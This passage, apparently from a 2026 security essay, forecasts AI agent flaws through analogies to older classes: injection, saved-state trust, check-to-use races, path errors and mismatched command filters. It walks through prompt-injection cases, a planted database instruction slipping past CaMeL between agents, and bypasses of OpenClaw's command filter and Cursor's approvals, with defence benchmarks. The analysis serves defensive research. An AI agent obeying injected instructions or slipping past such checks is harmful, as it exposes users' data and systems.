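The injection rows lead to two forecasts for the same class. Flaws in which a framework passes outside text to a shell should decline once developers use the existing remedy. Prompt injection has no proven remedy yet, so it should persist much longer.

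One attack can also meet the conditions for more than one class, as the malicious supplier's email does. A forecaster who adds up attacks across classes needs a rule to avoid counting such cases twice.

Meeting every condition only makes a flaw possible. To estimate how many people will report, the forecaster still needs a base rate.

Old cases can suggest conditions that are not obvious from the newer names. Abbott and colleagues described systems that saved a running program's state to a checkpoint file so that it could restart after a crash. The file included control information that users could edit, so a user could restart the program with greater privileges than before. Fifty years later, Li and colleagues forged a record in the saved transcripts of three coding agents, and all three loaded it as a genuine message from the user when the session resumed. In both cases, the system saves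 state that affects authority and trusts that state when reloading it. A forecaster would have to check separately whether an outsider can alter the transcript, which depends on what else can write to the user's files.

The flaw in this kind of resumption has a close precedent from 1976. Li and colleagues still list it among their five problems without an operating-system counterpart because they think agents lack the property that the old defence needs, and they may be right about the defence.

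### Memory corruption as a negative case

A method that finds every old class in every new system isn't much use, so it should also identify a class that ought to be rare. Memory corruption is a good candidate because it has been so common elsewhere. *The Bug Framework*, a classification from the US standards institute NIST, defines a buffer overflow as a case where software can reach memory outside an array's boundaries through that array. An attacker can use it only if the code accesses memory without an effective boundary check and an untrusted party can influence the position or amount of data.

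Agents easily meet the second condition because they constantly take in outside data. The first mostly fails in agent frameworks written in Python or TypeScript. If a Python program tries to write to item 600 of a 512-item list, it gets an error. In TypeScript, an ordinary array grows. The code may contain the same mistake as *fingerd*, and the agent may crash or behave oddly, but it doesn't overwrite neighbouring memory.

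Both conditions can hold, however, in the software that runs the model. Much of it is native code, written in languages such as C++ for speed, and it may process model files, images or very long inputs that a stranger prepared. The conditions can also hold in compiled libraries that a Python framework calls, and in the Python interpreter, which is mostly written in C.

The forecast should therefore treat the framework's own code and the native components separately. Memory corruption should be rare in the framework's Python or TypeScript code, so applying the base rate for all software would predict far too many such flaws there. For native components, the record of other native libraries is a better starting point. A single estimate for "AI agents" would depend mainly on how many native libraries the forecaster included.

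If several out-of-bounds writes appeared in a framework's own Python code, with no native library involved, this prediction would have failed and the conditions would be wrong.

### Conditions that match everything

Rewording the class can easily make a failed prediction of memory corruption look correct. If the definition becomes "untrusted input changes something that controls what the system does next", it includes prompt injection. Li and colleagues describe prompt injection through outside content as control-flow hijacking by untrusted input, and the comparison helps explain the problem because memory corruption and prompt injection both involve a missing boundary. But the definition would be a very poor rule for scoring forecasts. Every prompt injection would count as a success for someone who had predicted memory corruption, even though checking array boundaries would do nothing to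 prevent it.

RISOS had this problem from the start. Abbott and colleagues generalised their memory example to any system that permits two or more asynchronous events, which are events with no fixed order. That covers practically every useful computer. Their next sentence is more useful because it identifies systems that regularly reclaim memory no active program is using as immune to the flaw in the example.

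Definitions can also be too narrow. Bishop describes the same flaw at three levels, from narrow to broad. A program might fail to reset PATH, the list of folders in which UNIX looks for commands, before starting another program. More generally, it fails to reset the new program's environment to a safe value. More generally still, it doesn't properly set up the new program's protection domain, meaning what the new program is allowed to access.

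Li and colleagues found that sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, inherited their parent's permissions. This appears to match the broadest definition of the class, but that definition would cover almost any agent with too much access. It doesn't match the PATH-level definition unless the agent happens to start a command in the vulnerable way. Under the middle definition, it matches if the sub-agent starts with settings that an untrusted party could have changed and that nobody reset. An investigator can check for such settings, but inherited permissions alone don't show that they exist.

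Bishop requires each condition to have a yes-or-no answer based on technical details. For forecasting, it would also be sensible to have two people apply the conditions separately to the same few agents. If they often disagree, the conditions need clearer wording. The forecaster should also be able to name a real system in which at least one condition fails, and an engineering change that would make that condition fail in other systems. The condition "the system trusts something it shouldn't" does poorly on this test because it describes nearly every security flaw after the fact.

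It is safer to write the conditions from older cases, and fix their wording and level of detail, before looking at agents. Someone who has already read a list of agent flaws can adjust the conditions, perhaps without noticing, until they fit the list. The definition can first be tested on older platforms, as long as these include some where the class stayed rare. If the conditions are also met on those platforms, the definition is too loose to use on agents.

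## Tracing injection from telephone signals to prompts

Injection requires untrusted input and an interpreter that can carry it out as instructions. The American telephone network met both conditions decades before anyone attacked a website.

### Five interpreters before the language model

In the 1960s, AT&T's long-distance switches controlled calls with tones on the same lines that carried callers' voices. A steady tone at 2,600 hertz meant that a line was idle. The switch at the far end interpreted the tones, and it responded the same way whether they came from another switch or a caller's handset. With a tone generator called a blue box, a caller could dial a free number, play the idle tone so that the far switch dropped the call, and then send the tones for a different number. The billing equipment still recorded a free call. In 1976, AT&T began moving the control signals to separate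 data links. On the converted lines, the switches carried a caller's tones only as sound.

The Unix shell, which runs typed commands, has the same weakness in text form. It gives some characters a special meaning. A semicolon, for example, ends one command and starts another. Many early web scripts pasted a visitor's input into a command line, so a visitor could add a second command by typing a semicolon. The remedy is for the script to bypass the shell by asking the operating system to start one named program and passing the input as a separate item in a list, where a semicolon is an ordinary character. However, most command-line programs treat an item that starts with a hyphen as an option, so the input can still change what the program does.

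SQL injection became public in December 1998, when the hacker magazine *Phrack* published an article by Jeff Forristal, writing as rain.forest.puppy. The interpreter here is the database engine. A quotation mark in a visitor's input can end a text value early, and the engine then reads whatever follows as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the input separately.

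In cross-site scripting, the interpreter is the browser. In February 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, a US incident-response group, warned that websites were copying visitors' input into their pages unchecked. If a forum displays a comment that contains a script, each reader's browser runs the script as though it were part of the forum's own code. The usual remedy is to encode the characters that introduce code so that the browser displays them as text. But the comment still travels in the same channel as the page, and one page can contain several languages that need different encodings, so a developer has to encode every insertion correctly. Modern page templates do much of this automatically.

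The fifth interpreter is the routine that rebuilds saved objects, such as a user's session, from a string of bytes. Some formats record which types of object to build or which functions to call, so an outsider who supplies the bytes can choose them, and some combinations run commands. Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence drew wide attention to this unsafe deserialization in Java in 2015. A safer program stores plain data and uses its own code to determine what to build, or accepts only a short list of harmless types.

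Developers have to apply these remedies in each new product, and cross-site scripting and SQL injection still led MITRE's 2025 ranking. That ranking counts reported flaws, so it doesn't contradict David C's remark that SQL injection is now rare on websites.

### How a parameterised query works

Suppose a shop's staff look up orders by surname, and careless code builds each SQL command by inserting the surname between single quotation marks. The name O'Brien breaks the command because the apostrophe ends the surname after the "O", and the database tries to parse "Brien" as SQL. An attacker deliberately ends the surname the same way, then adds valid SQL.

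A parameterised query avoids this in five steps:

1. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the surname will go.
2. The program sends this command to the database engine without any surname.
3. The engine parses it into fixed operations: go through the orders, compare each surname with value 1, and return the matches.
4. The program sends "O'Brien" separately as value 1, which programmers call binding the parameter.
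5. The engine runs the operations. It compares the seven characters with each stored surname and never parses them as SQL.

These steps protect against injection because the engine works out what to do before the untrusted text arrives. But a placeholder can hold only a value, so if visitors can choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to check their choice against a fixed list. Some database libraries instead escape special characters in the value and insert it into the command themselves, so safety depends on the escaping. The flaw also returns if other code later pastes the stored surname into a new command.

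### Old injection flaws in agent software

Anthropic's mcp-server-git lets a model use Git, a program for tracking changes to code, for example to compare two versions of a project. The model supplies the name of a version, and the server passes it to Git's command line. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), older releases did this without checking the name. Git would treat a name that began with a hyphen as an option, and one such option writes output to a file of the caller's choice, so anyone who controlled the name could overwrite files. The repaired server rejects names that begin with a hyphen and confirms that the name identifies a real version before using it.

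The sources disagree about how to classify CVE-2025-68144. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) calls it a critical command injection and describes an attacker running shell commands. The NVD entry labels it CWE-88, argument injection, gives GitHub's severity score of 6.3 (medium), and mentions only file overwrites. NVD's label is probably more accurate, because the first check in the fix deals with options, not shell characters. A forecaster who counted only CWE-78, OS command injection, would miss this flaw. The fixed version is also uncertain, since NVD gives 2025.12.17 but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated on 20 December, gives 2025.12.18.

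This is a conventional recurrence. A prompt injection could lead a model to send the harmful value, but anyone who can call the server directly could send it too, and the fix is the same either way.

Similar carelessness is common in MCP servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers and classed 81% as "taint-style", meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation. That category is broader than injection, so the 81% can't serve as a base rate for injection. In one of the paper's examples, a server that converts web pages to plain text would fetch any address it received, including pages on its own internal network. This was not injection, because no interpreter executed the address as an instruction.

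Shi and colleagues propose protecting these servers by adding security guidance to the tool descriptions and having the model review each planned call. In their tests with 792 malicious prompts, attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time. But the vulnerable code stays in place, so the guidance does nothing against someone who calls the server without a model. The approach also makes the safety of ordinary code depend on the model, which is the component that prompt injection targets.

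Two of the older classes can also combine. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) describes an attack that the security company Check Point found against LangGraph, a framework that saves an agent's state so that it can resume later. Some applications let users search these saved states, and LangGraph put part of the user's search filter directly into an SQL command. A crafted filter made the database return a row that nobody had saved. LangGraph then rebuilt the objects in that row, which let the attacker run code on the server. The attack didn't require manipulating the model, and it worked only where an application exposed the search to outsiders and used the vulnerable SQLite component. LangGraph's developers have fixed both flaws. Abbott and colleagues described much the same trust in saved state in 1976, in their account of editable checkpoint files.

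Check Point also found a version that went through the model. In a pre-release version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, one user's injected prompt could place harmful data in a saved state, and the server would run that data when another user rewound the session.

Flaws like this involve two interpreters, the model and whatever processes its output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) identified 41 recorded vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit only through a language model. In 20 of them the model produced code or an expression that the software ran, and in 7 it produced a database query. A parameterised query is little help when the model writes the whole command, because the programmer has no fixed part to send first. Developers instead have to limit what the command can do, for example with a sandbox or a read-only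 database account. That may partly explain why automated repair tools did worse on these flaws than on ordinary ones.

### Why a prompt has no bound parameter

The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In the early examples, the attacker typed the instructions directly into an application. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads later. The attacker does not need access to the application, and the user has done nothing wrong.

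A developer can imitate the first step of a parameterised query by writing "Summarise this email" and leaving a slot for the email. The framework can mark the start and end of the slot with reserved tokens and remove any copies of those tokens from the email, so that its sender can't forge the boundary. But a database engine turns the command into fixed operations before it fills the slot. A language model has no equivalent stage and computes the next token from the developer's sentence, the email and the boundary marks together.

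*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) tested marks of this kind on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using 320 attacks written to fit their surroundings. The attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time with the marks and 28.8% without them. The increase could be chance, but the marks did not act as a barrier.

Better marks would not solve the whole problem, because the model has to use the meaning of the email to summarise it, whereas a database can compare two surnames without using their meaning. A sentence such as "The meeting has moved to Friday, so please tell the team" is both information and an instruction, and whether an agent should act on it depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted.

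### What the NCSC's argument leaves open

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". By December 2025, David C was rejecting the comparison. He also warned against blocking known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

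His account of the mechanism is stronger than his forecast that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection. Software around the model might still enforce the boundary that the model lacks, and he recommends safeguards of this kind. He lists a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, which introduced CaMeL, among the first major publications on them. He and Debenedetti's group largely agree about the model but differ over how much a surrounding system can guarantee while still doing useful work.

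### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second model reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) both describe its parts. Applied to the earlier request to answer a supplier's email with a delivery date, it would work roughly like this:

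1. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in restricted Python: get the supplier's latest email, find the order number, open that order's file, find the delivery date, and send the date to the supplier.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, and the planning model never sees their contents.
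3. When a step requires understanding text, such as finding the order number, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it, and it carries the tags over to anything calculated from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies.

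If the email contains a hidden instruction to attach another document, the quarantined model may follow it and return nonsense. But the program has no step that attaches documents, and the quarantined model can't add one. The email only fills a slot in a program that the planning model finished before the quarantined model read the email, much as "O'Brien" fills a slot in the database command. This protection works only if the tool descriptions are trustworthy, because the planning model reads them.

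The supplier could still give a false value, such as a competitor's order number, and receive the competitor's delivery date. Parameterised queries have the same limitation, since they don't stop a database from storing a false address. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to catch this, provided someone has written a suitable policy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that prevents a confidential document from being emailed to someone without permission to read it, even if the address came from injected text.

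The tags can also miss some dependencies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks branches in a program. Suppose a variable starts as "no" and changes to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depends on the email. More careful tracking could close this gap, which is in the interpreter's code, not in a model.

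### Protection and its cost in usefulness

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents that handle banking, workplace messages and travel. It used first a fixed attack of the kind found in most benchmarks, then an adaptive attack in which another model rewrote the injected text up to six times, learning only whether each version had worked. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini. The no-defence figures combine the paper's results for the three areas.

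| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Uses a model to remove injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Plans tool calls from the request; a model judges departures | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
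| Progent | Restricts tool calls with a policy | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Requires sensitive values to trace back to the user | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from untrusted data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeeded. This is the clearest example of the limits of fixed tests, and it fits David C's warning about blocking known wording. The defences that restrict actions did better because rewording an instruction doesn't change which actions they permit.

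Across the five models in the main comparison, CaMeL kept the success rate of both kinds of attack between 0% and 1.8%, but it completed only 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63% to 89% without a defence. ROPE seems to offer a better compromise, but *AutoDojo* and ROPE share several authors, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Progent reduced task completion only slightly on the first set of tasks. On a second, more open-ended set, it completed 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini, against 46.7% for the undefended agent.

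CaMeL may reduce task success less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step after reading a result, whereas CaMeL can only follow a path that the planning model anticipated. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions.

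A loss of 13 points may be acceptable for payments but too much for a general office assistant. Parameterised queries involve no such loss, because a shop can look up surnames just as well with them. Developers therefore have less reason to adopt CaMeL everywhere, even if its protection is sound.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL's separation can fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent queried a database agent for information about job applicants, then instructed a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider. The first two agents correctly handled it as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole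 message as a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

This is the same mistake as binding a surname safely in one query and then pasting it into the text of another. The researchers' fix resembles a bound parameter. Each agent sends its instructions in one field and data from tools in another, and the interpreter blocks instructions that depend on a tool's output.

On a benchmark of 949 attacks per model, the attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% with no defence to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the repair. The repair lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might still have worked. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the results cover attacks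 that change an agent's plan but not those that only feed false values into it.

### Requests that delegate the instructions

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If a user says "Do what Alice asked in her email", the planning model has to know what Alice asked, but CaMeL prevents it from finding out. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that every design that separates a planning model from a reading model has this limit. Such requests are also the most dangerous. In the *AutoDojo* tests, Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside text determine the action, and in 43.3% where the user specified everything. The 87.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

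ARGUS, the defence that Weng and colleagues propose, lets the agent act on outside text. It records which pieces of text led to each proposed action and uses language models to label suspicious passages. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS checks whether the text not labelled suspicious supports the action and whether the action stays within the user's request. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and the agent still completed 87.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 92.5%. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, 5.9% succeeded.

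The results are good for requests that CaMeL can't handle, but they come from one small model, and the checks are model judgments that an attacker can try to influence. Stopping an attack also didn't usually let the agent finish the user's task. Under attack, the agent completed 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% without it.

### Low success rates and repeated attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of 2026 in these sources, a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

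Even a 0.5% success rate matters if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.005 and 200 attempts, this is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some targets are harder than others, so the figure is only a rough guide. Defenders can also notice repeated failures, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls. A correctly parameterised query has no comparable rate, because every injection attempt fails for the same reason.

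Forecasts about prompt injection should therefore specify whether the attacker gets one attempt or many, and whether the attacker can adapt. They should also set a minimum level of usefulness for the agent, because an agent that refuses every task would resist every injection. A forecast of a solution by a given date could require that a defended agent withstand adaptive attacks and still complete nearly as many tasks as an undefended one, including tasks that depend on instructions in outside text. None of the defences measured here meets that standard.

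## Tracing races, path errors and mismatched filters

An agent can do harm even when nothing in it treats data as instructions, because its framework may approve one file, command or price and then act on another. Three kinds of flaw can cause this. In a check-to-use race, the only one that depends on timing, something changes between the check and the action. In a path error, a program checks where a file's path appears to lead, but the operating system follows it somewhere else. In a filter mismatch, a program approves the text of a command, but the shell interprets it differently.

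### A file swapped between two steps

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a race in *binmail*, a Unix program that delivered mail by appending it to the recipient's mailbox file. The program ran with full administrator rights, so it first checked that the mailbox was an ordinary file, not a link to another file.

| Moment | Mail program | Attacker | Where the mailbox's name leads |
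|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that the mailbox is an ordinary file | | The attacker's mailbox |
| 2 | | Deletes the mailbox and creates a link with the same name | The system's password file |
| 3 | Opens the mailbox by name and adds the letter | | The system's password file |

If the letter contains a suitable line, the attacker can now log in as the administrator without a password.

This race meets the same two conditions as the one in *xterm*: a gap between check and use, and an attacker who can change where the name leads. Bishop and Dilger also worked out when the second condition holds for a long path. Let *w* be true if an untrusted user can change where a name leads during the gap. For a file *f* inside folders *d*₁ to *d*ₙ,

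*w*(path) = *w*(*d*₁) or *w*(*d*₂) or … or *w*(*d*ₙ) or *w*(*f*)

A script is therefore exposed if someone else can replace any one folder in its path. For example, a colleague who can rename the folder above the script can put another in its place, even if only the owner can edit the script itself.

### The same race on other platforms

*Case Studies of Protection System Failures* (Saltzer, 1975) describes a mainframe operating system that deleted files on request. The system read the file's name from the user's own memory, checked that the user was allowed to delete that file, then read the name again to delete it. A second program run by the same user could change the name between the two reads. One time-sharing system had several dozen flaws of this kind. The system could have fixed them by copying the name into protected memory and using only the copy.

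On Unix, the race often involved temporary files, because many programs created them in a folder that every user could write to. *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) lists 224 pairs of Linux file operations that could create such a race. Some pairs contain no obvious check. For instance, a program that deletes a file and then creates a new one with the same name relies on the name staying free. Wei and Pu also found 20 public advisories about these races from 2000 to 2004, including 11 about races that let an attacker gain administrator access. In 2008, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues put much of the blame on the file-system interface, because it gave programmers no simple, portable way to do several important tasks safely.

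Web applications have the same problem with balances. If a customer with $100 of credit sends two requests to spend $80 at the same moment, the site may read the balance for both before it subtracts either amount. Both requests then pass the check, and the customer spends $160. In 2015, the security researcher Egor Homakov used a race like this to create extra money on Starbucks gift cards.

The file version of the race reappeared in containers, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer. In 2019, Aleksa Sarai disclosed a race in Docker's command for copying files to and from a container. Docker worked out where a path led inside the container, then used the path a moment later with full rights over the host machine. In between, a program in the container could insert a link that redirected the copy to the host's files. Some agent frameworks, including OpenClaw, use Docker containers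 as sandboxes, so such flaws can weaken an agent's defences even if the framework's own code is correct.

### Where reentrancy fits

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from it, worth roughly $50 million at the time. For each withdrawal, the contract checked the investor's balance, sent the money and then set the balance to zero. But sending ether to another contract can run that contract's code. The attacker's contract used this to request the same withdrawal again before the DAO had set the balance to zero, so the new request passed the check. The attacker repeated this many times.

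Like a check-to-use race, this attack depends on a gap in which an untrusted party can act. But the attacker didn't have to win a race, because Ethereum runs one transaction at a time and the DAO itself passed control to the attacker before finishing its own work. The attack worked because the balance stayed the same after the check when it should have fallen, whereas the *binmail* attack relied on the file changing.

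Developers prevent reentrancy by reducing the balance before sending the money, or by refusing a second withdrawal until the first has finished. Making the whole transaction uninterruptible from outside doesn't help, because the interruption comes from within. Forecasters should therefore give reentrancy its own condition, that a program hands control to an untrusted party before updating its own records. An agent framework would meet this condition if it asked an outside service to pay a refund, recorded the refund only when the service replied, and accepted new requests from that service in the meantime.

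### What "Mind the Gap" measured

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) conducted the first dedicated study of check-to-use races in agents, *Mind the Gap*. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. Removing the prompt-injection tasks and any that needed fewer than two tool calls left 66. For each of these, they read the correct sequence of calls and checked whether a later call relied on something, such as an email or a calendar, that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. They marked 56 of the 66 tasks as exposed.

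These attacks include swapping a configuration file after the agent has checked it. The 56 tasks are opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. The labels show that a gap exists, but an attacker would also need a way to change that particular calendar or account in time, so the result doesn't mean that 85% of agent tasks are vulnerable in practice.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

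- **Prompt rewriting** uses a model to reword the user's request so that the agent is less likely to plan a check followed by a separate action.
- **State integrity monitoring** has GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and list pairs of calls that could form a race. Software then watches for those pairs, stops the second call and alerts the user.
- **Tool fusing** joins a risky pair into one tool, which runs both steps without going back to the model in between.

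| Defence | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Plans with a possible race, out of 66 | Fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | Possible races detected | 25% in the correct sequences, 14% in the agent's own |
| Tool fusing | Average gap between two calls in Slack tasks | Fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three | Completed runs containing a possible race | Fell from 12% to 8% |
| All three | Average gap | Fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds |

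Rewriting barely helped, perhaps because the requests were already so specific that the agent had little choice of tools. The monitor missed most races because it relied only on tool descriptions, whereas the researchers had also considered the user's request and the plan.

The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with 55 exposed plans out of 66, which is 83%. It may include only the plans that the monitor flagged. If the monitor caught 14% of the 55 exposed plans, it would flag about eight, or 12% of 66. The improvement to 8% would then mean about five flagged runs instead of eight, with most of the possible races uncounted both times.

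The shorter gap is the more convincing result. But even 0.07 seconds may be enough for an attacker's program that is already waiting, since Wei and Pu wrote working attacks on Unix programs with gaps of only milliseconds.

### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them, and Cursor asks the user to approve each entry. Up to version 1.2.4, it did not ask again if the command changed. Someone with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command with a malicious one. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer without a warning. Check Point reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in 2025, and version 1.3 fixed it by asking for approval again after a change.

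Here the gap between approval and use can last for weeks, so the attacker does not need to time the substitution precisely. The flaw is also a conventional recurrence, because Cursor would run the substituted command whatever the model did.

The changeable names in OpenClaw's sender lists caused a similar problem. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that Telegram users can give up their usernames, and whoever claimed a permitted one next would inherit the permission. OpenClaw now accepts only the permanent number that Telegram gives each account, and its developers wrote a tool to convert old entries. The tool looks up whoever holds the username when it runs, so if the username has already changed hands, the wrong person gets permanent access.

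### Paths that lead outside the permitted folder

CVE-2025-68145 affected mcp-server-git, the Anthropic server that also had the argument-injection flaw. Users could start the server with a setting that restricted it to one repository (a project's folder and history). But every tool call carried its own repository path, and older versions didn't properly check that path against the restriction. A call with a neighbouring repository's path could therefore make the server work there instead.

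He and colleagues attribute this to incomplete normalisation, the step that turns a path into its plain, final form. The CVE record describes a simpler mistake, in which the server never checked the later paths against the restriction. The repaired server works out where both paths lead before comparing them.

A file path check shouldn't rely on the path's text alone, because the text can be misleading. If the permitted folder is `/work/orders`, a path can begin with those characters, then go up one folder and down into the payroll files. A separate folder called `/work/orders-old` also begins with them, and a link inside the orders folder could lead anywhere on the machine. A safe check follows every link and shortcut first, compares the result folder by folder, and passes that same result to the tool. In OpenClaw, Suwansathit and colleagues counted eight path-traversal advisories in which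 the software checked the path before following its links.

Even a correct comparison can fail if an attacker replaces a folder with a link immediately afterwards. This is the same kind of race as in *binmail*, so a complete fix has to address both the path error and the race.

### Filters that read a command differently from the shell

OpenClaw can restrict an agent to a list of permitted commands. Its filter reads the text of a command to identify the program and options, and decides whether to allow the command. The shell then reads the same text by its own rules. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three cases where this approach failed, all patched between 22 and 24 February 2026.

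In one case, the shell removed a certain pair of characters and joined the text on either side, but the filter did not. A second command could therefore appear after the filter had already approved the text. Another case involved programs that bundle many smaller programs and use the next word in the command to choose which one to run. If a user permanently approved one use of such a bundle, OpenClaw recorded the whole bundle as approved, and the agent could then run other commands through it without asking. In the third case, the filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened form.

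The developers fixed these separately, and the bundled programs required a new module. Each fix brings the filter's interpretation closer to what will happen. But the filter has to match the behaviour of the shell and every permitted program, so more differences are likely.

Bypassing the shell, the usual remedy for shell injection, would also be a more lasting fix for the first case, because the filter could inspect the same list of arguments that the program receives. It wouldn't solve the other two cases, which depend on how each program reads its arguments. A sandbox can limit the damage in those cases by checking the file or network address when the program tries to reach it, however the command was written.

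### Binding the check to the use

The common fix is to make sure the program checks and uses the same object. On Unix, a program can open a file once, then check it and write to it through a file descriptor, which refers directly to the open file. An attacker who changes the file's name after it is opened can't redirect the write.

A file descriptor doesn't prevent the file's contents from changing, so an approved script still needs a fingerprint and a private copy. Cursor similarly needed to tie approval to the command itself, not just to an entry in a list.

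The other approach is to combine the check and the use into one step. A shop's database can subtract $80 in a single command that runs only if the balance is at least $80. If the balance is $100 and two of these requests arrive together, the first leaves $20 and the second fails. When the check has to happen much earlier, the program can attach a condition to the later action. For example, a calendar tool might move a meeting only if its entry still has the version number that the agent read.

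### When a model plans during the gap

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine custom-built pages and five real sites. In one task, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed every test in which a price or other information changed, or a login code or similar step expired. The three agents that resisted pop-ups and shifting layouts selected a named element of the page, such as a button, whereas the others clicked a position on the screen where something else might have appeared.

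Telling an agent in its standing instructions to watch for changes made no measurable difference. If the model looks at the page again, it needs several more seconds to decide what to do, and the page can change again in that time. Ordinary software therefore has to do the last check.

Jiang and colleagues built such a check for one of the agents. It recorded changes to the page while the model planned, and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. It blocked the race in all 14 cases, with ten runs of each. The remaining gap was about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. They could not fully close it because browsers have no command that checks a page and clicks on it in one step. They propose adding one that clicks only if a stated condition still holds. Until then, the check will also stop the agent for some harmless changes, such as a new advertisement,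 which are common on many pages.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the gap between screenshot and click for an agent that controls a whole desktop. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds over ten tasks and once exceeded 13 seconds. In one attack, a hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button after the agent had taken its screenshot. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked on the attacker's window in all 45 trials. Qwen3.6-plus never did, but only because it aimed slightly below the area the window covered.

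Checking just before each click whether the screen or the list of open windows had changed caught this attack every time. It missed nearly all attacks that changed a web page invisibly, because the two screenshots were identical. These attacks require the attacker to already be running a program on the user's desktop, which offers many easier ways to cause harm. Jiang and colleagues' results are more worrying because the attacker in their tests controls only a website that the agent visits.

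Long gaps also make some older defences, such as locking, less practical. A database can lock a record for a few milliseconds without anyone noticing, but locking a shared calendar while a model plans or waits for a user to return would hold up everyone else. Conditional actions suit agents better because other people can keep working, and the agent has to plan again only if something relevant changed.

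Races in agents are also harder to find in advance. Bishop and Dilger's tool searched source code for risky pairs of file operations and found a race nobody had reported. In an agent, the model chooses the sequence of tool calls for each request, so searching the source code won't reveal the full sequence.

### Why the records may undercount races

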